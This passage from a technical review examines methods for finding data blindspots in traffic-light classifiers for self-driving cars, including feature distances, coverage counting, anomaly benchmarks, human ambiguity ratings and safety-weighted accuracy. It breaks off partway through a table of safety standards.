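Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this problem because it doesn't use a mean. The algorithm measures the distance from the new image's features to those of the closest training image, or the tenth closest if engineers want to keep a single unusual example from skewing the result. The dusk image is at least 4 units from its nearest neighbour, while a typical midday image is a small fraction of a unit from its own. This method needs more memory and search time than a list of means. For a training set as large as Autoware's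 58,600 images, with 500 features each, it would require storing 29 million numbers, which a computer can manage.

### Feature collapse

All of these distances fail if the network has already erased the difference they are meant to measure. Suppose a feature is a lamp's green brightness minus its red brightness. A lamp with green at 60 and red at 50 gives a value of 10, and so does one with green at 200 and red at 190, so no calculation on that feature can recover how bright either lamp was.

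Training encourages such losses of information, because a network that only has to name a colour can ignore nearly everything else in the picture. It may therefore map a night image, or even a green shop sign, onto the features of an ordinary daytime green light, a problem called feature collapse. The distance between their features would be close to zero, and the classifier would probably also be confident. The late layer that Rajendran and colleagues chose is especially prone to this, because by that stage the network has kept mainly what it needs to choose a label.

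One remedy is to build a network that is less prone to mapping different inputs close together. In a residual layer, the output is the input plus a learned change. If the learned changes for any two inputs differ by at most half the distance between those inputs, the outputs stay at least half as far apart as the inputs. Spectral normalisation enforces this limit by shrinking a layer's multipliers whenever they would stretch distances too much. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. After ten such layers, the outputs are guaranteed to keep only about a thousandth of the original distance. A gradient penalty instead raises the error measure during training when the output changes too little or too much in response to small changes in the input.

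Both techniques preserve distances between inputs, which for images are differences between pixels. Moving the camera slightly can change more pixels than adding a distant pedestrian, so a network that preserves these distances may not represent what matters on the road. Engineers can instead train the network both to name the colour and to rebuild the image from its features, which forces it to keep more information. Or they can take the features from an earlier layer or from a separate network trained on a broader task.

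### Counting named conditions

A feature distance shows that an image is unusual, but not why. Engineers can also label each training image with its conditions, such as weather, time of day, road type and object class, and count the images for each condition. Madala and Do list weather, road types, signs and markings, and other road users among the elements of an operational design domain, and point out that each element has its own attributes, such as the type and colour of a pedestrian's clothing.

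Even a short list of driving conditions produces many combinations. Four kinds of weather (clear, rain, fog, snow), three times of day (day, dusk, night), three types of road (city, suburban, rural) and three traffic-light colours make 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations. Five more conditions with three values each would bring the total to 26,244. Many combinations, such as an amber light on a rural road in snow at dusk, are so rare that a fleet might take years to record them.

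Pairwise coverage requires only that every value of each condition appear with every value of each other condition in at least one image, whatever the remaining conditions are. The short list has 63 such pairs. Each image covers six of them, and 12 well-chosen combinations cover them all. Twelve is the minimum because four kinds of weather and three times of day make 12 pairs, each needing its own combination. With the five extra conditions, a few dozen combinations would be enough.

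Counting pairs would reveal the gap in the imaginary classifier's training set. With only daytime images, the set can cover at most 43 of the 63 pairs, because the other 20 all include dusk or night. A driver can also use the list of missing pairs to decide what to record, which isn't possible with a distance of 4.2.

Software testers use pairwise coverage because a single condition or a pair of conditions triggers many of the faults in ordinary programs. It's less clear that this holds for neural networks. A set of 12 combinations can include snow at night, red lights in snow and red lights at night, and still contain no red light in snow at night. One image per pair is also far too little to train on, so pairwise coverage is better as a minimum for planning data collection and tests than as evidence that the training set is complete. *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning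 with Ontologies* (Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues, 2024) similarly notes that combinatorial testing in general broadens the tests but doesn't ensure that the engineers built the model without bias.

In their own study, the researchers examined the training data for an emergency vehicle detector. They began with an ontology, a structured list of concepts and the relations between them. It divided the vehicles into six categories, including ambulances, fire vehicles and tow trucks. Another ontology covered image quality: blur, contrast, lighting, resolution and how much of the vehicle was hidden. The researchers labeled every image with these concepts, then used database queries to count the images for each concept. A count of zero or far below its target indicated a gap.

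The idea that measuring coverage can reveal data blindspots was tested with three detectors, each trained on a different set of 504 images. One set covered every concept, one had no tow trucks and one had no haze.

| Training set | Tow trucks identified | Vehicles identified in haze | Overall precision | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 15 of 16 | 10 of 15 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| No tow trucks | 0 of 16 | not compared | 0.38 | 0.46 |
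| No haze | not compared | 6 of 15 | 0.74 | 0.46 |

The result for tow trucks is dramatic but almost inevitable, because a detector cannot learn a label that never occurs in its training data. The haze comparison is closer to the night-image problem, since the vehicles were familiar and only the conditions were new. The gap for haze was four images out of 15, and with only one trained model on each side, it could easily be chance. The full set contained only 20 hazy images, many of them clear photographs to which the researchers had added artificial fog. Overall precision, the share of detections that were correct, differed far more between the models than 20 images can plausibly explain, so other differences between the training runs may have affected the haze result too.

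Vonderhaar and colleagues aimed for 84 images of each vehicle category in the full set, but their queries returned 103 images with ambulances or other medical vehicles because some pictures contained more than one vehicle. Counts can reveal gaps only in conditions that someone has listed. The image-quality ontology left out rain, snow and reflections, so a training set without them would have passed the coverage check. Measuring feature distance requires no such list, which is the main reason to use both methods.

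### Driving benchmarks for unknown objects

Most tests of coverage methods on driving images use objects that the training set lacks. The usual task is anomaly segmentation, in which an algorithm scores each pixel by how likely it is to belong to an unknown object. The known objects are generally the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes. For example, the algorithm has to find a deer or a lost tyre without having been trained on either as a class.

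SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark by Chan and colleagues, has two tracks. The anomaly track contains 100 test images from the web, in which 26 types of unknown object, such as animals and unusual vehicles, can appear anywhere in the scene. The obstacle track contains 327 test images, some taken at night or in snow, with 31 types of object on the road ahead, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. The test labels are secret, so researchers must submit their predictions to a server.

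The two standard measures are average precision and the false-alarm rate. Average precision is high when the pixels with the highest scores belong to unknown objects. Random scores would get about 14 out of 100 on the anomaly track but 0.3 on the obstacle track, where the objects are tiny. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary pixels that the algorithm marks as anomalous when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels.

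Mahalanobis distance did badly in the original tests. On the anomaly track, its average precision was 20.0, not much better than chance, and its false-alarm rate was 87%. On the obstacle track, its average precision was 20.9. Chan and colleagues attribute these results to domain shift, a general difference between the training and test images, such as a new road surface. Mahalanobis distance scored 55.0 on LostAndFound, an older obstacle dataset recorded with the same setup as Cityscapes, which supports their explanation. The distance evidently responds to harmless gaps in coverage, such as unfamiliar asphalt, as well as to dangerous objects, and a car that braked for both would be unusable.

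The best method in 2021 used extra images of unfamiliar objects to train the network to spread its probabilities evenly across the known classes when it saw such objects. Its average scores were 85.5 on the anomaly track and 85.1 on the obstacle track. But Chan and colleagues also counted whole regions, requiring an overlap score above 0.5, and found that the method missed 115 of 262 anomalous regions on the anomaly track and marked 421 false ones.

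Scores have risen since then. *LARAD* (2026) lists a 2023 method, RbA, at 90.9 on the anomaly track and 91.8 on the obstacle track. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports a 6.4-point gain on the anomaly track over Mask2Anomaly, another strong method, and attributes the improvement mainly to fewer false alarms in ordinary background.

Yan and Elger's method needs no further training. Their program finds the area that a segmentation network labels as road, fills in its outline and looks for holes, since an object lying on the road leaves a gap. It passes each hole to CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, which compares the patch with short descriptions of the 19 known classes. If no description fits well enough, the program marks the patch as an anomaly. The table compares the method with others on real images from LostAndFound,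 as relabelled for the Fishyscapes benchmark, and on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 images of animals, rocks, debris and other hazards. Each cell gives average precision and then the false-alarm rate.

| Method | LostAndFound (Fishyscapes) | RoadAnomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence alone | 6.0 / 45.6% | 20.6 / 68.4% |
| Maskomaly, the method they extended | 17.2 / 35.7% | 73.2 / 28.9% |
| Yan and Elger, with extra descriptions of unusual objects | 75.0 / 11.2% | 75.6 / 28.9% |
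| RPL+CoroCL, trained with unfamiliar objects | 70.6 / 2.5% | 71.6 / 17.7% |
| RbA, trained with unfamiliar objects | 70.8 / 6.3% | 85.4 / 6.9% |

Their program has the highest average precision on LostAndFound, but its false-alarm rate of 11.2% is still very high for a car. Anomalies cover about 0.2% of the pixels in these images. If the program caught 95% of the anomalous pixels, about 4,600 in a typical frame, it would also mark about 190,000 ordinary ones. Training with unfamiliar objects cuts false alarms considerably, but engineers have to choose stand-ins for objects they haven't foreseen.

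Some recent scores are close to perfect. *LARAD* reports a false-alarm rate of 4.0% on RoadAnomaly. On Fishyscapes Static, it reports an average precision of 98.0 and a false-alarm rate of 0.04%. But Fishyscapes Static consists of Cityscapes scenes with objects pasted in, and Yan and Elger think this favours methods trained on pasted objects. The RoadAnomaly result is more informative because it comes from real photographs.

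HyperAI's *Anomaly Detection On Road Anomaly*, a web page of published scores, lists cDNP, a nearest-neighbour distance method, with an average precision of 85.6 and a false-alarm rate of 9.8% on RoadAnomaly. These scores are far better than those of Mahalanobis distance on SegmentMeIfYouCan, but the images and underlying networks differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the distance measure.

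Later benchmarks test things that SegmentMeIfYouCan does not. CODA (2022) tests detectors that draw boxes around objects, using about 1,500 real driving scenes with unfamiliar objects and unusual examples of familiar ones. *SAFe* (2026) describes several more, including OoDIS and ISSU. OoDIS labels each anomalous object separately, so an algorithm must tell adjacent objects apart. ISSU has its own training set, so researchers can test methods both on familiar kinds of scene and after a change of dataset. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025) covers Spotting the Unexpected, which moves the task into three dimensions. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) introduced ComsAmy, which adds more varied weather and scenes.

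The emphasis on objects leaves out cases like Image 2, where a green light at night is a familiar object in an unfamiliar condition. Chan and colleagues explicitly do not count merely visual novelty, such as a car in a new colour, as an anomaly. They also collected 85 extra images at night and in extreme weather, but excluded them from their experiments because the domain shift was so large. A good score on the anomaly track is therefore little evidence that a method would flag Image 2.

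### Choosing varied scenes to label

Engineers who find gaps in their data must decide which new images to label. Choosing those with the highest distance scores can waste much of the budget on near-copies. If the unlabelled pool contains 10,000 night images from one drive, for example, they may all score about 4.2, and thousands of them would be selected. Diversity sampling is designed to select images that differ from one another as well as from the training set.

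*Language-Driven Active Learning for Diverse Open-Set 3D Object Detection* (Greer, Antoniussen and colleagues, 2024) uses CLIP to look for data blindspots. CLIP learned to match images with captions, so its features reflect much of what a person might mention about a scene. They also don't depend on the driving model. The algorithm, VisLED, converts each scene image to CLIP features and groups similar images into clusters. It first selects images that are alone in their cluster, then those in clusters of two, and so on until it has enough scenes. In a variant, CLIP first sorts the images by the class of object they appear to show, and VisLED then looks for unusual images within each class.

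The researchers tested both versions on nuScenes with a detector that combines camera and laser data. They enlarged the training set in steps of 10% of the available data and measured average precision.

| Share of data labelled | Random choice | VisLED | VisLED, sorted by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31.0 | 32.1 | 28.9 |
| 20% | 38.0 | 41.7 | 40.6 |
| 30% | 44.9 | 46.9 | 45.3 |
| 50% | 49.9 | 51.7 | 51.0 |
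| 100% | 52.9 | – | – |

With half the data, VisLED came within about one point of the detector trained on all of it, though random selection was only three points behind. The gain was largest with 20% of the data, when sorting by class improved precision by around 10 points for bicycles and 5 for motorcycles. Each makes up about 1% of the objects in nuScenes, so a random sample contains few of them. The algorithm had probably selected nearly all the available examples of both by that point, and its advantage shrank as more data was added.

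Choosing images by entropy still did better overall. Greer and colleagues expected this because entropy targets the weaknesses of the particular detector under test. VisLED needs no trained detector, so a team can label its selection once and use it for several models, and the algorithm can pick out a new type of object before anyone has created a class for it. But a scene with an unusual CLIP embedding may be easy for the detector, and a scene with a common one may be hard.

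CLIP features can also miss small details. In his doctoral thesis, *Towards Safe, Human-Centered Autonomous Driving*, Greer (2024) shows a difficult case from a test on 500 images, in which some scenes differed from near-identical ones only by a few distant pedestrians. A traffic light at the same distance takes up just as little of the image, so a method that describes whole scenes may need to work on cropped patches to find gaps in traffic-light data.

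## Human-identified blindspots, found by people who know the concept

Neither the uncertainty score nor the distance score flags Image 3, the invented picture with two lights, although the classifier outputs red and the light for the car's lane is green. The classifier lacks the concept that a traffic light governs particular lanes and that a driver should ignore the lights for other lanes.

If another car photographs the same junction at the same moment from the left-turn lane, the correct output for that picture is red. If the network's features record the colours of the lamps but not the car's lane, both pictures produce the same features, which is another case of feature collapse. Every score computed from those features is identical for the two pictures, so a threshold must flag both or neither, but a person who knows how lanes work can tell the pictures apart at a glance.

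Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) make the same argument about robots and self-driving cars in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*. They argue that methods that look for unusual inputs need features that distinguish those inputs, and that uncertainty estimates are misleading when those features are missing.

Scores can sometimes reveal a missing concept. If the training set had equal numbers of correctly labelled pictures from both lanes, the same features would be paired with "red" half the time and "green" half the time. Training would push the two probabilities towards 0.5, and the high entropy would flag both pictures. The model could instead give red a confidence of 0.93 if nearly all the training pictures of such junctions came from the left-turn lane. Scores are therefore most likely to miss a concept when the training labels rarely or never depend on it.

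### Rating how ambiguous an image looks

Rajendran and colleagues propose collecting human knowledge while people label images. The annotator names the colour of the light and also rates the image's perceptual ambiguity, meaning how unclear the correct label seems. The table paraphrases their five levels and adds ratings for the four invented images.

| Level | Meaning | Invented images |
|---|---|---|
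| Very low | The label is easy to identify | Image 4, pedestrian crossing |
| Low | There are distractions, but the label is still easy | Image 2, night |
| Medium | The label is somewhat ambiguous | – |
| High | Hidden or ambiguous details make the label hard to choose | Image 1, glare; Image 3, two lights |
| Very high | An unusual case that matters for safety | – |

Rajendran and colleagues object to a simpler system that would let annotators reject any image that seems unclear, because it would remove many slightly ambiguous images that make the training set more varied.

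People can't rate millions of images, so a small second network learns to predict the rating. It takes features from an inner layer of the main classifier as input and is trained on the annotators' ratings. Once it is accurate enough, it can rate the unlabelled images, and the algorithm sends those with the highest predicted ambiguity to annotators. A wrong prediction may waste an annotator's time, but it doesn't directly change the main classifier's output.

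The second network keeps learning as new ratings arrive, which creates a risk of catastrophic forgetting. A network that retrains only on recent examples can lose what it learned from earlier ones. For instance, a long run of night images might spoil its predictions for glare. Rajendran and colleagues guard against this with two stores of examples, called buffers:

1. When the network's prediction matches the annotator's rating, the image may go into the familiarity buffer, which holds a representative sample of what the network already predicts well.
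2. When the prediction and the rating differ, the image goes into the unfamiliarity buffer.
3. Once the unfamiliarity buffer is full, the network retrains on the contents of both.
4. The algorithm then picks the most varied images from both buffers to refill the familiarity buffer, and empties the other one.

The second network inherits any gap in the main classifier's features. If those features omit the car's lane, the second network must predict the same ambiguity for the two pictures of the junction. It could still learn that pictures with one red and one green lamp tend to get high ratings, and flag both. That would be enough for choosing images to label, because an annotator would supply the right answer for each, but it would not determine which light a moving car should obey.

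### Ambiguous images and missing concepts

An image can look ambiguous to a person without involving a concept that the model lacks. Image 1 is rated High because glare makes the lamp hard to read, and knowing more about traffic wouldn't help. Image 4 is rated Very low because anyone can see that the light is red. The classifier still outputs green.

Even for Image 3, the rating depends on who gives it. A new annotator might hesitate between the two lights and choose High. An experienced driver would see that the left-turn light doesn't matter and might choose Low, since the label is easy despite a distraction. The person best able to spot the classifier's conceptual gap may therefore give the image a lower rating. Rajendran and colleagues recognise part of this problem in one of their examples, a photograph taken from a middle lane. They call its label ambiguous at first sight, but resolve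 the ambiguity by working out that the light for traffic going straight applies.

The top level, Very high, causes a different problem because it depends on safety as well as difficulty. A lamp hidden behind a branch at an empty junction may be impossible to read and still not qualify. The second network would have to learn both difficulty and danger from a single scale.

Comparing the annotator's label with the classifier's output would be more direct. A disagreement on an image that the annotator found easy suggests that the person has knowledge the classifier lacks. This test would flag both Image 3 and Image 4. But it works only after someone has labelled the image, and an algorithm that used entropy or distance to choose images for labelling would not select either one.

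### Blindspots that people reveal by correcting an agent

In 2018, Ramakrishnan and colleagues used human disagreement in this way to look for blindspots in agents, programs that learn which action to take by trial and error. In their example, an agent trained in a simulator without ambulances has no feature that distinguishes an ambulance from a large white car. It has learned to keep driving past white cars, so it also keeps driving when an ambulance approaches.

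More training in the simulator can't fix this. Teaching the agent to pull over for ambulances would also make it pull over for white cars, because the two look identical to it. The researchers therefore leave the agent's behaviour as it is and train a separate model to predict where it needs help.

They call an observation $o$ a blindspot if the agent's action $\pi(o)$ is unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks like $o$ to the agent. The observation "large white vehicle behind" is a blindspot even if the vehicle is nearly always an ordinary car.

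A supervisor who sees the real situation provides the information through corrections or demonstrations. With corrections, the agent acts and the supervisor steps in when an action is unacceptable. An intervention counts as an "unacceptable" label for that observation, and no intervention counts as "acceptable". With demonstrations, the supervisor acts and the software compares each action with the one the agent would have chosen, counting it as acceptable if the two match and unacceptable if they differ.

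Both forms produce noisy labels. The agent may pass a hundred white cars and collect a hundred "acceptable" labels, then get an "unacceptable" one for an ambulance that looks the same to the agent. Demonstrations add another kind of noise, since two different actions can both be fine. If the supervisor changes lanes where the agent would have slowed down, the agent's choice may not be a mistake.

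A majority vote handles conflicting labels badly. *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"* (MIT CSAIL) gives the example of an agent that acts acceptably nine times out of ten in the ambulance situation, which a majority vote would label "safe".

### Estimating how reliable the labels are

Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead use the Dawid-Skene method, which dates from 1979 and estimates the error rates of observers without knowing the right answers. Here it estimates three quantities: the share $\alpha$ of observations that are blindspots, the share $b$ of "unacceptable" labels that a blindspot tends to get, and the share $s$ that a safe observation tends to get. For an observation with $u$ unacceptable and $a$ acceptable labels, the probability of a blindspot is

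$$P = \frac{\alpha\, b^{u}(1-b)^{a}}{\alpha\, b^{u}(1-b)^{a} + (1-\alpha)\, s^{u}(1-s)^{a}}$$

The algorithm starts with a rough probability for each observation, the fraction of its labels that are "unacceptable". It uses these probabilities to estimate $\alpha$, $b$ and $s$, then puts the estimates into the formula to get better probabilities. It repeats both steps until the values converge.

Suppose the estimates are $\alpha = 0.1$, $b = 0.3$ and $s = 0.02$. An observation with three unacceptable labels out of ten then has a 97% probability of being a blindspot, although a majority vote would label it safe. With only one unacceptable label, the probability is 7%, because an occasional harmless mismatch is the more likely explanation.

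Corrections don't produce harmless mismatches, so the researchers set $s$ to zero for them. A single intervention then raises the probability to 100%. Ten acceptable labels in a row lower it to 0.3% but not to zero, because the next white vehicle might be an ambulance.

These probabilities cover only observations that the supervisor has labelled. To cover new observations, the researchers train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Blindspots are rare, so they repeat those examples during training to keep the forest from classifying everything as safe. They then set its threshold so that the share of predicted blindspots matches the estimate of $\alpha$. When the finished model predicts a blindspot, the agent queries the supervisor for an action.

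This last step works only if the missing feature is correlated with features the agent observes. For example, if ambulances are usually large and white, the forest can learn to call for help near large white vehicles.

### What the two games showed

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method in two simple video games. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. The "real" version, which the agent plays only after training, adds bad fruit that the agent should avoid but can't tell from good fruit. In FlappyBird, the agent steers a bird between pipes and learns to fly high. The "real" version includes copper pipes that require flying low, and the agent can't observe what a pipe is made of. In both games, the agent loses 100 points for the worst mistakes.

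A program with full information acted as the supervisor. A strict supervisor accepted only the best action, while a lenient one accepted any action except a serious mistake. The table gives results for the lenient supervisor. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of one, measures how well the model predicted blindspots on unlabeled observations.

| Source of labels | Catcher, F1 | FlappyBird, reward | FlappyBird, share of actions with a request for help |
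|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 0.52 | −125 | 14% |
| Demonstrations | 0.27 | −186 | 23% |
| Demonstrations, with each mismatch reviewed | 0.15 | −373 | 5% |
| None, agent never asks | – | −316 | 0% |
| None, agent always asks | – | 13 | 100% |

Corrections worked best. The FlappyBird agent asked for help with 14% of its actions and closed about 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking. That is a good use of the supervisor's time, though a reward of −125 means the agent still made some very serious mistakes.

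The agent did worse with reviewed demonstrations than with no help, even though the supervisor had checked every mismatch and removed the false alarms. This happened because the labels came from a good demonstrator, who stays far from bad fruit. Almost any action is acceptable at that distance, so the review marked those observations as safe. The agent then moved towards the fruit without asking for help, into a region that no demonstration had covered. With unreviewed demonstrations, the false alarms had made the agent ask more often, which happened to keep it away from the fruit.

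The researchers also gave the supervisor randomly chosen situations to judge. With the lenient supervisor, the F1 score in Catcher then rose to 0.70 when the supervisor judged the agent's actions directly and to 0.83 when the software compared actions. With the strict supervisor, both scores were 0.99. But a person can't sensibly judge driving from a random sequence of unconnected moments, and a car can't enter dangerous situations just to collect labels.

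### Imperfect supervisors and unseen dangers

In the 2020 journal version, Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested an imperfect supervisor by making the demonstrator in Catcher choose any acceptable action at random instead of always the best one. With 50,000 labels, the accuracy of the Dawid-Skene method rose from 48% to 93%. With a perfect demonstrator, some safe observations had no mismatches and others had a few, and the algorithm separated these two groups instead of separating safe observations from blindspots. Random choices spread the mismatches more evenly, which removed the misleading division.

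Better labels didn't improve the agent's reward, which fell from 45 to −10 because the algorithm now underestimated how common blindspots were, and the agent asked for help 15% of the time instead of 29%. When the agent's own training was also imperfect, the labels were 94% accurate and the reward was 18. The abstract's claim that relaxing both assumptions improved performance therefore holds for predicting blindspots but not for reward in this test. The researchers got better results by using a third of the labels on perfect demonstrations, to estimate how common blindspots are, and the rest on varied ones.

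A supervisor who corrects the agent early prevents it from reaching the most dangerous situations, so those never get labels. To label them, the journal version adds a model of how one situation leads to the next and copies each "unacceptable" label a few steps ahead, to situations the agent would probably have reached. In Catcher, the agent then did about as well as one trained on real mistakes without anyone stepping in. In FlappyBird, its reward came closer to that of an agent that always asks. Adding corrections to a fixed set of demonstrations also helped in both games.

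No human supervisors took part in either version. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that real people react late, so the software might attribute an error to the wrong action. The Catcher agent observes only three numbers, which makes it easy to collect many labels for the same observation, but a camera almost never records exactly the same picture twice. The researchers suggest grouping similar observations before combining their labels, but they didn't test this.

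### Working out which light applies

Engineers who know that the lane matters can build the concept into the system. They often do this by projecting traffic lights from a map into the camera image, as Autoware does. Polley, Pavlitska and colleagues (2024) note in *TLD-READY* that errors in the map, the camera's calibration and the vehicle's estimated position make the projection unreliable, so the software has to search a large area around each projected point. The method also requires each light's height, which few maps record.

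Simple rules, such as obeying the largest and highest light in the picture, avoid the need for a map. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025) notes that such assumptions often fail at complex junctions. In Image 3, the rule would give the wrong answer if the left-turn light hung closer to the car.

Polley and colleagues use the arrows painted on the road. One network finds the arrows and identifies their directions. A second model selects the arrows that apply to the car, based on each arrow's direction, size and position in the image. The software then matches those arrows to lights. For example, it matches a right-turn arrow to a right-turn light if there is one, and otherwise to a plain round light. If the car is too close to the stop line for any arrows to be visible, the software uses the ones it detected earlier. For Image 3, it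 would pick the straight-ahead arrow in the car's lane and match it to the green light.

The second model's reported accuracy in picking out the relevant arrows is 96% on the DriveU dataset. This figure excludes any errors in matching arrows to lights. On ten test drives in Karlsruhe, the network still found the arrows reliably, but the second model gave inadequate results. Its inputs include positions and sizes in the image, which probably changed because the test car had a different camera. Even when people know the right concept, a model trained on one camera may not be able to apply it with another.

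Traffic can also show which light governs which lane. *Semantic Map Learning of Traffic Light to Lane Assignment* (2023) describes a method that compares vehicles' movements with the state of each light. If cars in one lane keep driving while a light is red, that light probably doesn't govern their lane. The algorithm adds up this evidence for each pair of light and lane. By default it assumes that every light governs every lane, which is cautious because a car that obeys too many lights will stop unnecessarily but is unlikely to run a red one.

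Two of the newest methods that Zhao and colleagues list work differently. A 2025 method matches lights to a graph of the scene built with laser data, and a 2026 method predicts both colour and relevance from camera images.

### Correcting the classifier with commonsense rules

A driver who misreads a light can often notice the mistake from what other cars are doing. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea through logical rules that check a neural network's output. For example, the software infers that the light is red if the vehicle in front has stopped at it. It can also infer this when a group of vehicles is crossing the junction and the car itself is not part of the group. As few as two vehicles count as a group if they do the same thing close together within 20 seconds.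 When the network's output conflicts with the rules, the software follows the rules.

The researchers tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 100 or 200 other vehicles in each of four simulated towns. The network had to decide whether a red light applied to the car. Adding the rules raised accuracy in all eight recordings, by 5 to 56 percentage points. In one, it rose from 26% to 81%.

However, the network was a weak starting point. In five of the eight recordings it was right less than half the time, which is worse than chance. One row of results also contains an error, since it lists an accuracy of 85% when its precision of 93% and recall of 99% imply at least 92%.

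In another test, the rules looked for obstacles that the network had missed. If several vehicles changed lane in the same place, away from any junction, the rules inferred that something was blocking the road. Accuracy with the rules was 100% in all four recordings, while the network alone scored between 23% and 93%. But every recording contained a group lane change, and every frame contained an obstacle, so a program that always answered "obstacle" would also have scored 100%.

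Kimbrell and colleagues tried to save computation by running the rules only when the network's uncertainty was high. They added noise to the traffic-light network and recorded accuracy with and without the rules.

| Recording | Network alone | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | 64% | 96% |
| Town 2 | 61% | 83% |
| Town 3 | 62% | 84% |
| Town 5 | 79% | 94% |

They ran a similar test with animals on the road, which were absent from the network's training data. The network alone detected none of them, and the version with rules detected 29% in one town and 33% in another. The researchers say the uncertainty model often failed to trigger the rules. The same weakness would affect Image 4, where the classifier is 90% confident that a red light is green. If a car had stopped in front, rules that always run could catch the error, but rules that run only when uncertainty is high might never be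 triggered.

Kimbrell and colleagues acknowledge that lights at one junction can govern different lanes, but they chose a simpler setting in which the network detects only the light that affects the car. None of their rules would determine which light governs which lane. The rules also need other traffic, because an empty junction has no vehicles to compare with the network's output. The researchers ran all their tests in simulation and leave real driving data to future work.

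## Safety blindspots, found by asking what an error would cause

The imaginary classifier makes a false stop in Image 3 and a false go in Image 4, where people may be on the crossing. Ordinary accuracy gives both mistakes the same weight.

Suppose two classifiers each misread 100 traffic lights in a million. Classifier A makes 90 false stops and 10 false gos, while classifier B makes 10 false stops and 90 false gos. Both are 99.99% accurate. But if one false go in 50 leads to a crash, and only one false stop in 5,000 does, A causes about 0.2 crashes per million lights and B causes about 1.8. Engineers who can label only a few thousand images should therefore start with those where a mistake could hurt someone, which they can't identify from entropy or feature distance because neither measures harm.

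Most perception errors also seem to do little damage. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, estimated how hard a car would have to brake or steer because of each error that three object detectors made on two driving datasets. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds for counting as critical. A search that treats all errors alike would spend most of its effort on these.

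### The criticality score

Rajendran and colleagues ask annotators to rate harm while they label. The annotator first estimates how misclassifying the light would affect the risk of an accident: negligible, light, severe or fatal. Unless the answer is "negligible", the next question is whether anything visible could make the light hard to identify, such as bad weather or an obstructed camera. An expert has given each such factor an exposure value, which the annotator doesn't see. The criticality score multiplies severity by the sum of these values:

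$$\text{criticality} = s\sum_{k=1}^{n} f_k\, e_k$$

Here $s$ is the severity, $e_k$ is the exposure value of factor $k$, and $f_k$ is one if the factor is present and zero if not. The only value the paper fixes is zero for "negligible" severity. Suppose that light, severe and fatal count as 1, 2 and 3, and that the expert has chosen exposure values of 0.5 for glare, 0.4 for darkness and 0.6 for a second traffic light.

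| Image | Consequence the annotator has in mind | Severity | Exposure | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, sun glare | Car enters a junction on red | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2, night | Sudden stop on a fast, dark road | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 3, two lights | Needless stop in slow traffic | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4, pedestrian crossing | Car hits someone on the crossing | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Image 4 scores zero although misclassifying it could be fatal. The view is clear, so the annotator finds nothing that could make the light hard to identify, and the severity is multiplied by zero. Every clear picture scores zero for the same reason, however many people are crossing. Elsewhere in the paper, the annotator answers the extra questions only when an image has both high severity and high ambiguity. Image 4 has very low ambiguity, so the annotator would never reach them.

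The calculation doesn't use the trained model, so a model that always classifies Image 4 correctly gets the same score as one that always misclassifies it. The definition of a safety blindspot, however, refers to misclassification by the specific model. The score measures how dangerous and difficult a scene looks to a person, and different things may be difficult for the classifier.

One fix is to replace exposure with the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong colours. For Image 4 this is 0.94, which gives 2.82 when multiplied by a severity of 3. Image 1 scores 1.20, Image 3 scores 0.95 and Image 2 scores 0.09, so the most dangerous error now ranks first. But the calculation requires the correct label, so it can't help engineers decide which images to label. It could help them decide which labelled images to repeat in training, which worked well for Haussmann and colleagues.

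The score has two smaller problems. Rajendran and colleagues describe exposure as an estimated probability, but it is a sum of factor values and can exceed one. For example, factors worth 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 add up to 1.2. If each could cause an error independently, the probability of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.79. The severity question also omits the colour the model wrongly predicts, although Rajendran and colleagues recognise that severity depends on it. For a red light, the annotator has to guess whether the error is reading it as amber or as green.

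As with ambiguity, a small second network would learn to predict severity for unrated images. One planned selection rule would average criticality with the other three scores.

### Safety-weighted accuracy

Rajendran and colleagues also propose to use harm when testing the finished model. A safety expert gives each test image a weight $w_k$ from one to four, based on the accidents that a misclassification could cause. If $c_k$ is one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, the safety-weighted accuracy is

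$$A_w = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

With weights of 3, 3, 1 and 4 for the four images, the total is 11.

| Model | Plain accuracy | Safety-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong only on Image 3 | 0.75 | 10/11 = 0.91 |
| Wrong only on Image 4 | 0.75 | 7/11 = 0.64 |
| Wrong on both, like the imaginary classifier | 0.50 | 6/11 = 0.55 |

Unlike plain accuracy, the measure distinguishes the false stop from the false go. But the imaginary classifier's score rises from 0.50 to 0.55 even though one of its errors could be fatal. This happens because its two wrong answers have an average weight of 2.5, slightly below the average of 2.75 for all four images.

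The result also depends on how the expert estimates exposure, because the paper derives the weights from severity and exposure, as in the criticality score. If Image 4 has no exposure because nothing obscures the light, its weight would presumably be one, the lowest possible. A model wrong only on Image 4 would then score 7/8, or 0.88, the same as a model wrong only on Image 3. To justify a weight of four, the expert has to define exposure as how often a car meets a busy crossing.

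### What the safety standards rate

The one-to-four scale comes from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. Three newer documents deal specifically with road vehicles.

| Document | Subject | Main decision |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Safety-related electronics in any industry | Safety integrity level, 1 to 4 |
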